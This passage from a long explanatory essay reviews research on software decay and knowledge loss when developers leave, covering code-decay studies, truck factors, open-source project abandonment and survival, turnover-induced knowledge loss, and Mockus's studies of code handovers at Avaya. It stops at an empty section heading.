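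Parnas does report one recovery. He asked an undergraduate to document a piece of software that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. Documenting it in his formal style meant examining every routine closely. The student suggested some changes, and the software worked again and now had documentation for later programmers. The student had revived a program without its author, which Naur had called strictly impossible. But Parnas doesn't give the program's size or say how long the work took, an expert in documentation had set the task, and nobody had yet tried to add anything new to the program.

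### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

In *Does Code Decay?*, Eick, Graves and colleagues (2001) looked at individual changes instead of growth curves. They had the full change history of the software for a telephone switch, the machine that connects calls. More than 10,000 developers had worked on the software over some 15 years, and each release had about 20 million lines. Most of their analysis covered one subsystem of roughly 100 modules and 2,500 files. People using about 500 login names had changed that subsystem under 27,000 modification requests.

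They call code decayed if changing it costs more, takes longer or gives a worse result than it should. Decayed code can work correctly, and it can be gaining value, since the changes that cause decay also add what customers want. In one of their examples, many of the switch's original abstractions assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, so developers who had to support mobile phones were working against the design.

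Nobody can directly observe how hard a change should have been, so the researchers looked for symptoms. One was the share of changes that touched more than one file, which rose from under 2 per cent in 1989 to over 5 per cent in 1996. The researchers concede that some of the rise may reflect the subsystem's growth.

The researchers also examined the separation between modules. They drew a map that placed two modules close together if developers had often changed them together. At the end of 1988, the map showed two clear clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, was 6.4. It fell to 3.8 a year later and was 3.6 in 1996. Almost all the loss happened in a single year, which looks more like the effect of a particular new demand than of steady wear. The researchers suggest that unanticipated functions helped destroy the separation.

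They also report a model that predicts which modules will have faults over the next two years. Each past change adds to a module's expected faults, and large changes add more than small ones. This effect fades with time. A change made a year ago adds 47 per cent as much as an equally large one made today, and a change made two years ago adds 22 per cent as much. Once the model included the size and date of past changes, adding a module's length or complexity did not improve its predictions. A companion paper by Graves, Karr and colleagues, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, likewise finds a module's history generally more useful for this purpose than measurements of its text. This kind of damage therefore lessens with time, presumably because developers find and fix the faults that a change introduced, whereas the merged clusters had not separated again by 1996.

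The evidence on cost is thinner. The company recorded working hours only for whole features, such as call waiting, and the researchers had usable figures for 54 of them. Features whose changes touched more files tended to take more hours. The full model, which also used the number of lines added and deleted and the time taken, explained 38 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale, and Eick and colleagues call the result suggestive and not definitive. (Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, developed a method for finding which factors had made changes harder over the years.)

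The decay may come from losing people rather than from age. Eick and colleagues list turnover among its causes, saying that it degrades an organisation's knowledge and puts inexperienced developers to work on the code. But a version-control database does not readily show who has left, and they mostly had to treat differences between developers as statistical noise. They tested whether modules that more developers had touched later had more faults, and found no effect. This test cannot settle whether turnover contributes to decay, because it counts ten colleagues who have shared a module for years the same as ten strangers who inherited it one after another.

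A reorganisation at one of the organisations working on the switch complicates matters further. At first each developer looked after certain modules, and a new feature involved the owners of all the modules it touched. Later the organisation assigned each developer a feature and let them change whatever modules the feature needed. More of the changes would then have come from people who did not know the module well, even if nobody had resigned. The new arrangement might also have increased the number of files in a typical request, which is the researchers' clearest symptom of decay.

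The study shows that software can become harder to change while a large, well-funded organisation still employs many people who know it. It cannot show how much faster this happens when those people leave, because that would require comparing code that lost its authors with code of the same age and kind that kept them.

### From evolution to servicing

Bennett and Rajlich (2000), in *Software Maintenance and Evolution*, divide a program's life into stages and treat the loss of people as a turning point. A team first develops a working version, and in the process acquires an architecture (the program's overall structure) and knowledge of the program and its users. During the next stage, evolution, the team can make substantial changes without damaging the architecture. Then comes servicing, when programmers can manage only small repairs, patches and wrappers (new code placed around old code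 that nobody wants to change). Eventually the owner stops servicing the program, and later switches it off.

To keep evolving, a program needs both a coherent architecture and a team with the knowledge to change it. If it loses either one, it drops into servicing. The two losses reinforce each other, because a less coherent architecture takes more knowledge to change safely, and people with less knowledge make changes that leave it less coherent. Bennett and Rajlich say the departure of key staff very often starts this decline. For the same reason, they consider it very difficult to outsource a program that is still evolving unless the team moves with it.

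On their account, whoever holds a program after losing its authors can still modify it but can't keep extending it for long. People with partial knowledge of a program can service it, and a typical engineer at the servicing stage looks after only part of the system.

They call the step into servicing irreversible "for all practical reasons", and give several grounds. They knew of no real project that had gone back. Tools for reverse engineering, the recovery of a design from code, had helped people understand programs but had not extracted a high-level design from which a team could rebuild a system. Reverse engineering takes highly skilled engineers and experts in the program's subject a great deal of time, and much of the design they recover may serve business rules that no longer apply. Above all, recovering the design restores only the technical half of what the program lost, not the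 human skills.

The lack of known reversals doesn't show how often a determined owner would succeed. By the time a program reaches servicing it has usually stopped being a core product, as Bennett and Rajlich point out, so its owner has little reason to pay for a recovery. Some programs also enter servicing by choice, because a company has moved its developers to the next version. Parnas was more hopeful about deteriorated software and described how a team could restructure it, though he warned that sorting out a family of divergent versions might take several years, with customers demanding changes throughout.

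By one estimate Bennett and Rajlich cite, programmers spend more than half of all maintenance effort on understanding the program, then discard that understanding when they turn to the next task. They argue that substantial documentation would accumulate if programmers wrote down what they had learned after each change. A team that did this for years while servicing an inherited program would be rebuilding the knowledge whose loss is supposed to be irreversible. Whether it could do so faster than its own patches damaged the architecture would depend on how many changes its customers wanted.

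### Code that nobody touches

All the damage described so far comes from changing code, so a holder might decide to leave it alone. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A Model of Large Program Development*, note that software does not physically decay as hardware does. Eick and colleagues also fitted a simpler fault model to the telephone switch, in which code had about two-thirds as many faults as otherwise similar code a year newer. Part of that advantage may be selection, since developers leave code alone when it works or when nobody uses it.

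Companies sometimes run a program this way. *Research Software Lifecycles and Stages* describes a phase in which the owner has stopped all servicing but tries to earn revenue from the system for as long as possible. Users have to work around known faults.

However, the machines and user expectations around a program keep changing even when its code does not. Parnas's first software product, built in 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994, he said, if he could have found a Bendix computer to run it on. Even then, nobody would have wanted it, because users had come to expect much more.

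Modern programs can stop compiling much sooner, because they depend on so much other software. In *There and Back Again*, Tufano and colleagues (2017) tried to compile over 219,000 past snapshots of 100 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source programs. On average, only 38 per cent of a project's snapshots still compiled. The main obstacle was dependencies that the build tool could not obtain or match up. If a library is no longer on the server the build downloads it from, the build fails, even though the project's own files are unchanged.

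The figure reflects more than decay, since programmers sometimes commit code that never compiled. A snapshot that compiles may also fail to run correctly. The figure concerns rebuilding from source, whereas someone who kept the compiled program and a suitable machine could go on using it after the source stopped compiling. But changing even one line of a Java program requires compiling it again, so a broken build blocks modification before anyone has had to understand the code.

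A careful owner can prevent much of this by storing the right version of every dependency with the code and keeping a machine that can run them. The alternative is to adapt the old code to newer software, and then understanding the code matters again. Suppose the invented training script sits untouched for five years, and the mathematics library it needs is now available only in a newer version, which reports the loss as a total over all the words in a batch instead of an average. The script starts normally, but the totals run into the thousands while the limit is still 12, so it skips every batch. A successor who only wanted to run the script now has to change it, and to do that she needs to know what kind of number the 12 was meant to limit.

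## Open-source projects that lost their core developers

Version-control records don't show when developers resign, which was a problem for the study of the telephone switch. Later researchers assumed that a developer had left after a long time without committing code. They have mostly studied open-source projects, because anyone can copy a project's whole history and because many projects have lost every developer they depended on. In Naur's terms those programs died, though some were later revived.

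### Estimating what developers know

A commit shows that somebody changed a file, not that they understood it. Researchers therefore assume that people know the files they created or have often changed, and that they know a file less well once others have changed it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, turn this into a score for each developer and file, called the degree of authorship:

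```
score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)
```

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file raises the score almost as much as making seven later changes. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and is also more than three-quarters of the highest score anyone has for it, so a file can have several authors.

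The truck factor, also called the bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. The name comes from a grim joke about how many of them a truck would have to hit. Avelino and colleagues assume that serious trouble starts when fewer than half of the files still have an author. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until the share of files that still have an author drops below half. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

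Suppose that the invented training script has grown into five files, and that three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have worked on it.

| File | Creator | Changes by Ana, Ben, Chloe | Two highest scores | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop | Ana | 10, 4, 0 | Ana 5.51, Ben 3.18 | Ana |
| Model | Ana | 6, 0, 1 | Ana 5.15, Chloe 2.83 | Ana |
| Settings | Ana | 3, 0, 2 | Ana 4.53, Chloe 3.18 | Ana |
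| Data loader | Ben | 2, 8, 0 | Ben 5.35, Ana 2.92 | Ben |
| Evaluation | Chloe | 0, 1, 5 | Chloe 4.99, Ben 2.88 | Chloe |

For the training loop, Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 × ln 5, or 5.51. Ben's is 3.293 + 0.656 − 0.321 × ln 11, or 3.18, which fails both tests. Ana is the author of three files. Without her, only two of the five files have an author, so the project's truck factor is 1.

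If Ben now splits the data loader into two files, the project has six files, and removing Ana leaves half of them with an author. The algorithm stops only when fewer than half the files have an author, so it removes Ben as well and reports a truck factor of 2, although nobody knows more about the program than before.

The formula is also slow to reflect a change of author. If Ana stopped working on the training loop, Ben would become its second author after nine changes, but she would remain an author until he had made 26. Avelino and colleagues calculated truck factors for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, and got usable replies about the results from developers of 62. For 49 projects, the developers agreed at least partly with the list of main authors. Those who disagreed mostly said that other people had since taken over. One developer of the programming language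 Clojure added that if code is old enough, even its original author sees it as if it were new.

The developers were less willing to agree that their project would be in trouble without the people on the list. Those from 30 projects agreed at least partly, while those from 27 disagreed, usually because they expected somebody else to step in.

Truck factors also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of installation recipes that users had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. A preliminary version of the same research, *What is the Truck Factor of popular GitHub applications?* (2017), gave 46 per cent of the 133 projects a truck factor of one, compared with 34 per cent in the 2016 paper. The web framework Rails scored 9 in 2016 and 455 in Cury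 and Avelino's *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), which used a formula based on lines of code and how recently each developer worked on a file. Rails has grown, but not enough to explain the difference. A low truck factor is probably a reliable sign that a few people wrote most of a project, but not a reliable count of the people who understand it.

### How many projects recover

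Three of the 133 projects had already lost their only core developer. Some problems in the library Metrics went unsolved for a long time, until another developer offered to maintain it. Homebrew-Cask, a companion to Homebrew, continued without trouble, which a developer credited to thorough documentation and to colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. Development of PocketHub, an Android app for using GitHub, almost stopped. One GitHub employee had been the author of 78 per cent of its files, and the company had abandoned the app.

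*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) looked for such cases on a larger scale. The study took the 500 most-starred GitHub repositories in each of six groups of programming languages and dropped those with short or damaged histories. Of the remaining 1,932 projects, 57 per cent had a truck factor of one and 25 per cent had a truck factor of two.

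The researchers then calculated the truck factor for each year of each project's history and looked for core-developer detachment, which occurs when all the developers counted in the truck factor have left. They treated a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the newest commit in the repository. However, 18 per cent of core developers had at some time come back after a break of more than a year.

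By this test, 315 projects (16 per cent) had lost all their core developers at least once. Most of the losses came in the first two years of development. A project counted as surviving if at least one new developer later joined its truck factor, and 128 of the 315 (41 per cent) survived. In 64 per cent of the surviving projects, the new developer arrived within a year.

One new core developer was enough for 86 per cent of the surviving projects. In 52 per cent of the survivors, all the new core developers had already contributed before the old ones left. In 41 per cent, all were newcomers who made their first commit afterwards, and the remaining 7 per cent had both. Newcomers alone therefore revived about 52 of the 315 projects, or one in six.

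Survival in this sense means only that somebody new changed enough files often enough. Nobody checked whether the changes were good. The programmers who ruined group B's compiler over ten years would probably have met this standard, so these survival rates overstate how often successors extend a program without spoiling its structure.

Half of the projects that did not survive still received at least 126 commits after losing their core developers, all from minor contributors, compared with a median of 505 for survivors. These commits look like the small repairs of Bennett and Rajlich's servicing stage, although the researchers did not sort them by type. Few of these projects seem to have been finished. The researchers read the introductory pages of all 187, and only one described its software as complete.

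Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and got much worse results. Nearly 90 per cent of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27 per cent of those had attracted a new one. (The paper's full title calls it a myth that the loss of core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, which is hard to square with the second figure.)

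The choice of projects probably explains much of the difference. Nourry and colleagues accepted projects with as few as 20 stars and ten contributors, so their sample includes many that few people would miss. Avelino and colleagues studied some of the most popular software on GitHub and excluded projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained.

The two teams also seem to have counted departures differently. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if someone else commits at least a year after that developer's last commit, so their 315 projects cannot include one where all work stopped on the same day. Nourry and colleagues describe a developer as gone after a year without commits. That definition would include such projects, which would raise the number of losses and lower the survival rate. If so, 41 per cent is roughly the survival rate for popular projects that somebody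 still cared about, and 27 per cent is closer to the rate for ordinary ones.

The studies disagree about which projects survive. Avelino and colleagues found that survivors were younger than the other projects when they lost their core developers, with a median age of 1,095 days against 1,460, and had fewer developers and commits. Nourry and colleagues found that survivors were older and had more contributors and commits. Both results could be right, because a small project that fails in its first year may have no one who wants it, whereas almost any project in Avelino's popular sample has users, and the older ones may need less work.

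The surviving projects had fewer files in both studies. This is consistent with understanding being the bottleneck, since a small program is easier to learn. But the algorithm would favour small projects even if understanding didn't matter, because a new developer has to change fewer files to count as a core developer.

### Who took over

Avelino and colleagues emailed 144 of the new core developers and received 33 replies. Of the 32 who explained why they had taken on the work, 17 were using the software. One of them used it in his own products and decided to fix a few bugs he was struggling with. Eleven wanted to contribute to open source, and five wanted to save the project.

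The obstacles these developers reported have little to do with Naur's theory. Of the 27 who answered this question, seven were short of time and five had trouble getting permission to change the main repository, in some cases because its owner had disappeared. Four mentioned having to keep the software compatible with what its users already had, three mentioned a lack of experience, and four had met no obstacles. The researchers don't list difficulty in understanding the code, unless that is what the three developers meant by a lack of experience. But everyone who answered had succeeded, and a developer who gave up because they couldn't understand the code would not have received the questionnaire.

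Friendly and active owners or members of the project were the most common source of help, mentioned by 12 of 29 respondents. One called the existing maintainer's responsiveness the key factor. A core developer can stop committing code and still answer questions, so some of these projects still had their authors' knowledge.

All this makes it hard to apply the survival rates to a closed team, one that has a copy of the code but has never worked on it and cannot reach its authors. Several differences suggest that such a team would do worse than these successors. Successors who had used a program already knew what it was for and how it behaved, which is part of what Naur meant by its theory. Open-source developers also tend to discuss their decisions in public, where a successor can read the arguments years later. Many successors had worked on the code before, and some could ask the people who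 wrote it. The projects were also small. The median survivor had 54 files when it lost its core developers, while a large company's codebase can have many thousands.

Other differences suggest that a closed team would do better. Core developers often leave a project because interest in it has faded, and the same loss of interest keeps successors away. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had more than 2,000 files and a truck factor of six. Five of the six core developers had left by May 2014, and the last left in June 2015. A non-profit organisation had funded the project, and its website has had no updates since 2014. A project like this can fail even if nobody finds the code too hard. A company that pays engineers to work on a program is already interested in it, and its engineers have time for the work. Lack of time was the obstacle that successors mentioned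 most often. The company also doesn't need anyone's permission to change its own copy.

These studies can't show how far the two groups of differences cancel out. The one-in-six figure for newcomers is a better starting point than 41 per cent, because it leaves out the projects that earlier contributors helped to revive. But it still includes newcomers who had used the software for years or exchanged messages with its authors. It also counts projects that no newcomer tried to revive as failures, so it is not the success rate of people who tried.

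The evidence against Naur is weaker than it first appears. Hundreds of programs kept changing after their core developers left, often because of one person's work. But Naur allowed that people with some knowledge of the original theory could revive a program, and most of the developers who took over may have had such knowledge.

### Files whose authors have gone

Large projects usually lose developers a few at a time, and with them the knowledge of particular files. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to measure this loss. It defines a file as abandoned when people who have left were the last to change at least 90 per cent of its lines.

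Rigby and colleagues counted how many files became abandoned in each quarter and described the results with two measures from finance, value at risk and expected shortfall. If a bank's value at risk is £10 million at the 95 per cent level, it expects to lose more than that on only one day in twenty. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst days. The researchers replaced money with files, so a project's "knowledge at risk" is the number of abandoned files it exceeds in only 5 per cent of quarters, and its expected shortfall is the average for those quarters.

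A project at the telecommunications company Avaya lost an average of 209 files a quarter. Its knowledge at risk, the loss that only the worst quarters exceed, was 642 files. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst quarters, was 797 files, almost four times the overall average. The figures were similar for Google's Chrome browser. A manager who planned for the average quarter would be badly prepared for the worst ones.

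Colleagues took over most of the abandoned files. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, Wilson's 2021 review of the study, reports that 81 per cent of the developers who did so at Avaya had at least a year's experience. At Chrome the figure was 54 per cent, and newcomers in their first quarter on the project took over only 16 per cent of the files. So the person who takes over a file after its author leaves usually knows the system around it, but when a codebase loses its whole team, nobody has that knowledge.

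Rigby and colleagues also simulated departures by choosing the leavers at random. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones, probably because people who have written a lot of the code are less inclined to leave. The researchers conclude that simple truck-factor estimates exaggerate the danger. This conclusion applies to ordinary turnover, where people decide individually whether to stay, but not to an organisation that has lost all its developers together, regardless of what each of them wanted.

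Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* repeated the study on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the public codebase behind Chrome. Expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the average loss.

| Project | Quarters studied | Average files lost per quarter | Expected shortfall | Shortfall ÷ average | Files in project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
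| GIMP (image editor) | 68 | 6 | 65 | 10.8 | 3,200 |
| Assimp (3-D models) | 23 | 4 | 25 | 6.3 | 600 |
| TrinityCore (games) | 21 | 66 | 298 | 4.5 | 12,000 |
| GitLab CE (code hosting) | 9 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 1,500 |
| Linux | 27 | 297 | 1,218 | 4.1 | 35,000 |
| Chromium | 22 | 268 | 700 | 2.6 | 30,000 |
| Kodi (media player) | 18 | 134 | 1,069 | 8.0 | 4,000 |
| Apereo CAS (logins) | 15 | 9 | 103 | 11.4 | 900 |

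These ratios are rough. The worst 5 per cent of 18 quarters is less than one quarter, so the researchers had to fit a smooth curve to the data and calculate the figure from the curve's tail. For most of the projects, expected shortfall mainly reflects one or two bad quarters. Nassif and Robillard repeated the calculation with two-week periods, which gave them many more data points, and again found many small losses and a few very large ones.

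As a share of each project's files, expected shortfall is about 3 per cent for Linux and 2 per cent for Chromium. Kodi is the exception at about 27 per cent. Even in bad quarters, most of these projects still had recent authors for nearly all their code. A closed team would start with none, so extending the curves to that case would be rash.

Nassif and Robillard also tracked what happened to abandoned files. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of these files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five projects more than half did. Only Apereo CAS got rid of its abandoned files quickly.

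This could mean that developers were afraid to touch code they didn't understand, but a file can also stay abandoned because it works and nobody needs to change it. Some developers who answered the 2016 survey said that losing a very stable file's author didn't worry them. A file also stops counting as abandoned only when current developers were the last to change more than a tenth of its lines. A successor could find and fix 50 subtle faults in a 1,000-line file, one line each, and the file would still count as abandoned. Conversely, someone who re-indents the whole file becomes the last person to have changed every line, and so counts as its expert without having read any of it.

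Wilson doubts that changes to files show who knows what in a project, but says he has no better measure. People who review every change to a file may know it very well without having committed a line. When they do, the abandoned-file measure overstates what a project loses when an author leaves. The error would be smaller for a team that has been shut down, because the reviewers are gone too.

### Newcomers, leavers and defects

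In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues looked for damage to the code itself, which counts of commits or abandoned files don't show. They studied five projects: AngularJS, Ansible, Jenkins, jQuery and Rails. They chose one release of each project and divided the project into 23 to 60 modules. For every module, they measured how much code newcomers to the project had changed in the six months before the release, and how much code the people who then left had changed in the six months before that. They compared these amounts with the number of later bug fixes relative to the module's size. They identified bug fixes by reading the commits, because automatic methods are unreliable, and this limited them to five projects.

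Modules in which newcomers had been more active tended to need more bug fixes. The correlation was clearly above zero in AngularJS, Jenkins and Rails, and uncertain in Ansible and jQuery. The leavers' activity had no clear connection with bug fixes in any of the five projects. In AngularJS, most of the leavers' activity came from one major contributor who was inactive for the six months before the release, but the modules he had worked on did not have an unusual number of bug fixes.

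The activity of developers who stayed throughout was also clearly linked to bug fixes in four of the five projects, so the data don't establish that losing authors does little harm and gaining strangers does more. Busy modules may have more faults, whoever works on them. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the newcomers' effect from the size of the module and the number of people who had worked on it, but they report that the resulting models were unusable. In an earlier study of one company's project, Audris Mockus found the opposite pattern, in which departures harmed quality and new arrivals did not.

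The lack of an effect from leavers is also weak evidence about losing a whole team. At least 80 per cent of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers at any time, so the projects had adapted to constant turnover, and most leavers had probably known little that others didn't. Developers who already knew the project also worked in every module that newcomers changed, and they could review the newcomers' changes and reject bad ones. If newcomers caused extra faults even so, a team of only newcomers should cause more. But the study gives no reason to expect that if newcomers and faults are linked only because busy modules have more of both.

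Counting bug fixes would also miss damage to a program's design, such as the damage group B's patches would have caused. The fixes in this study came from branches that developers keep only to repair a particular release, so counting them would not show whether the next large feature had become harder to add.

### When the author did not write the code

All these studies assume that people understand the lines they commit. That was never quite true, because programmers have always copied from one another, and language models have made it less true. Cury and Avelino tried to estimate how much this matters for the truck factor. They found source files on GitHub in which developers had left links to ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in the conversations with the lines committed along with the links. On average, 39 per cent of the code was an exact copy.

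They then recalculated the truck factors of 24 popular projects as if ChatGPT had written part of the code. They randomly selected 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of each developer's files and subtracted 39 per cent of the lines that the developer had added to them. Of the 120 new truck factors, 86 were lower than the original and one was higher. The median fall was two developers.

The experiment was a simulation and did not measure anyone's understanding. It assumed that developers learn nothing from the lines they copy, although some people study what they paste. It also relied on links from conversations that developers chose to share, nearly all of them in small projects with one or two contributors. Developers who paste from a chat window must still at least fit the code into the project, while someone who uses a coding agent may commit a change without having typed or read any of it.

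Researchers usually take a falling truck factor to mean that fewer people share the knowledge of a project. If a model wrote the code, there may be parts that nobody on the team has ever understood, even before anyone leaves. If such a team left, the project would lose less knowledge than the commit history suggests. Their successors would start at less of a disadvantage, but only because the original team had not understood the code well either.

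## Company studies of code passed to new people

Companies assign people to inherited code and pay them to learn it, so their records are better evidence of how hard such code is to work on than open-source histories are. Companies also keep staff directories, so researchers can tell people who have left from people who have only stopped committing code.

Audris Mockus used company records at Avaya's research laboratory to compare developers' output with that of the people they took over from. In a later study, he looked at whether customers reported more defects after staff had left.

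### Finding out who took over from whom

In *Succession*, Mockus (2009) was mainly interested in offshoring, where a company moves work to staff in another country. He called the person who handed over the code the mentor and the person who received it the follower. He matched records of code changes, which went back to 1990 for some projects, with the staff directory. This took some investigation because people's logins and staff numbers changed over the years.

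Mockus had to infer who took over from whom, because the records don't include this. He reasoned that a mentor would have changed many of the same files as the follower, but earlier. The best of his four measures counts the files that a possible mentor changed before the follower did, and gives a file more weight if those two people made most of the changes to it.

Suppose a new engineer, Dora, joins the invented laboratory where Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote the training script. Before she arrived, Ana had changed the training loop 10 times and Ben 4 times. Ana had also changed the settings file 3 times and Chloe twice. Dora then makes 6 changes to the loop and 5 to the settings. Ana and Dora together have made 16 of the 20 changes to the loop and 8 of the 10 changes to the settings, so Ana's score is 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6. By the same calculation, Ben scores 10/20, or 0.5, for the loop, and Chloe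 scores 7/10, or 0.7, for the settings. Under this method, Ana becomes Dora's mentor because she has the highest score.

It would also pick Ana if she had resigned before Dora arrived and the two had never spoken. Mockus says mentors and followers generally don't need to communicate, so "mentor" in his study sometimes means only "predecessor".

Mockus checked the method on ten followers whose real mentors he had identified through interviews. Each follower had between 127 and 177 possible mentors. On average, eight other people scored higher than the real mentor, whereas a random order would have put about 75 ahead. The real mentor came first for only two followers, and between 20th and 24th for three. His earlier slides on the same research, *Transfer of Code Ownership, Implicit Teams, and Organizational Tomography*, explain that the mentors in the worst cases had also handed work to many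 other developers, whose work was closer to the follower's. The method is therefore good at finding the right group of people but less good at identifying the mentor within it.

### How much the new people changed

Mockus then used the method to find 1,012 mentor-follower pairs. For each pair, he calculated the ratio of the follower's productivity to the mentor's, defining productivity as the number of code changes a developer made per month.

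He modelled the logarithm of this ratio, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a number that multiplies the ratio. The coefficient for offshoring is −0.63, and e^−0.63 is about 0.53. An offshore follower's ratio was therefore a little over half that of an otherwise similar follower who was not offshore.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Multiplies the ratio by | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
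| Offshore handover | −0.63 | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| Code from a product that was not the mentor's main one | −0.68 | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Medium-sized product, compared with a small one | −0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| Large product, compared with a small one | −1.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.42 |

For an offshore handover of a large product, we add the two coefficients, −0.63 and −1.21, to get −1.84. The model therefore predicts a ratio about 0.16 times that for an onshore handover of a small product, if everything else is the same. Because the model has no interaction term, it assumes that offshoring lowers the ratio by the same proportion for large products as for small ones.

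(Mockus also found lower ratios when the mentor had worked mostly on a single product. He puts this effect at up to a half, although the coefficient he gives for it, −1.41, would mean about a quarter.)

Mockus's coefficients only compare handovers with one another, so they don't establish that a company needs six new engineers to replace one old one. Mockus does convert his results into staffing advice, saying that offshoring takes two people to replace one and that the largest products take three. But the predicted output of a new engineer also depends on how well followers do in the easiest handovers, which are onshore and on small products. If the mentors all made 20 changes a month and an onshore follower on a small product also makes 20, the model predicts about three for an offshore follower on a large product. If the onshore follower makes only 10, the prediction is between one and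 two. The advice about two people for one is right only if onshore followers on small products fully match their mentors.

They probably didn't. The earlier slides give average ratios for fewer pairs at three of the company's sites, labelled A, B and C.

| Code moved from | To | Pairs | Follower's changes per month ÷ mentor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 76 | 0.41 |
| B | B | 32 | 0.43 |
| C | C | 32 | 0.24 |
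| A | B | 17 | 0.29 |
| A | C | 6 | 0.19 |
| C | B | 22 | 0.11 |

Even when the code stayed at one site, followers made only 24 to 43 per cent as many changes as their mentors. When it moved from site C to site B, they made 11 per cent as many. These figures can't serve as the missing baseline, because they mix products of different sizes and some of the groups are tiny. But they suggest that taking over code usually went with a large drop in output, whether or not the code moved overseas.

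### What the drop in output means

Some of this drop may have nothing to do with understanding. The method tends to select mentors who made a large share of a file's changes, so they are likely to be unusually prolific, and most developers would seem less productive by comparison. Mentors may also have worked on a product while it was growing quickly and handed it over when it needed fewer changes, in which case their own output would have fallen if they had stayed.

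Distance could account for much of the offshoring effect. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus found that work items split between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar items done at one site. A delay that long could halve a developer's monthly output even if the developer understood the code perfectly, although developers waiting for an answer on one item can often work on another. A team that had the whole codebase in one building would avoid such delays, but it would have nobody at the other site to ask.

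The number of changes per month is a crude measure. It counts a corrected spelling mistake the same as a new feature, and it varies with whether people save their work in many small changes or a few big ones. For anyone who shares Naur's concerns, it also rewards the wrong behaviour. The programmers who filled group B's compiler with patches may have made many changes per month, while a follower who spent three weeks studying the structure and then made the one change that fitted it would have appeared to do almost no work.

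Low output might even be a sign of care under a theory that Mockus borrowed from research on how organisations absorb newcomers. Some newcomers preserve the traditions they find, while others change them. He expected preservers to have lower ratios because they have to learn from the mentor's example, and he expected offshoring to produce more preservers because it is a more formal process. The offshore ratios were lower, as he predicted. But he measured the followers' output and not what they did to the design, so they may have been carefully preserving it or just struggling with it.

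The date of the handover made no clear difference, although Mockus had expected handovers to improve as the company gained experience of offshoring. He also found that the ratio fell roughly with the square root of the number of followers a mentor had. With four followers instead of one, each would have about half the ratio, so the four together would make only about twice as many changes as a single follower. This would be expected if followers learn from a mentor whose time is limited. However, a mentor who did enough work to need four successors has a high output, which would lower the ratio even if the mentor taught them nothing.

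The company studies don't compare followers who worked with their mentors with followers who only inherited the files, which would be the best test of Naur. If he is right about how newcomers learn, the first group should do much better. Mockus's ten interview cases were offshoring arrangements, in which the company had deliberately moved the work. For the 1,012 pairs, the records don't show which followers had months of guidance and which had none. We can't assume they all had help, so we can't say how much worse a team with no help would do.

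### Departures and customers' complaints

Counting changes doesn't measure their quality. In 2010 Mockus published a study of customer-reported defects in a large software project, which Aranda reviews in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011). Code was more likely to have these defects when people had recently left the organisation responsible for it, and more generally when that organisation had recently changed. The arrival of newcomers made no apparent difference. Aranda suggests this may be because they get simple tasks at first.

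According to Aranda, the technical complexity of the code mattered more than any of the organisational changes in the study. Still, the measures of those changes together explained over 20 per cent of the variation in how prone the code was to faults. Departures were only one of the changes, so they would explain less on their own.

Aranda writes that the changes "hurt" the software, but an association in one project can't support a claim that strong. The people who left may have taken knowledge with them, and those who remained may have made mistakes without it. However, people also tend to leave when something else is going wrong. A company that is cutting a product's budget may lose staff, reduce testing and move the remaining developers around within a few months, and any of these could let more defects through.

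Foucault and colleagues found the reverse in their five open-source projects, where bug fixes correlated with newcomers' activity but not with leavers'. The two results may be compatible. A company can keep newcomers away from difficult code, but open-source newcomers choose what to work on. Someone who leaves a company has usually worked there full time and may be the only person who knows certain modules, whereas most people who leave an open-source project have contributed little.

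When researchers repeated Mockus's analysis on Google's Chrome browser, they found fewer defects after release in parts of the code with more people leaving and in parts with more people joining, which fits neither earlier pattern. They had adjusted for how many developers shared each part, but that number changes with arrivals and departures, so the statistics may not have separated the effects properly. Results across these studies are too inconsistent to give a reliable figure for how many extra defects a departure causes.

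All these studies also miss damage to a program's design, which customers don't notice until, perhaps years later, the next feature takes much longer than the company promised. Companies have good commercial reasons to care about what customers notice, and *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme at Avaya that used a measure of quality as customers perceive it.

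### Kinds of departure

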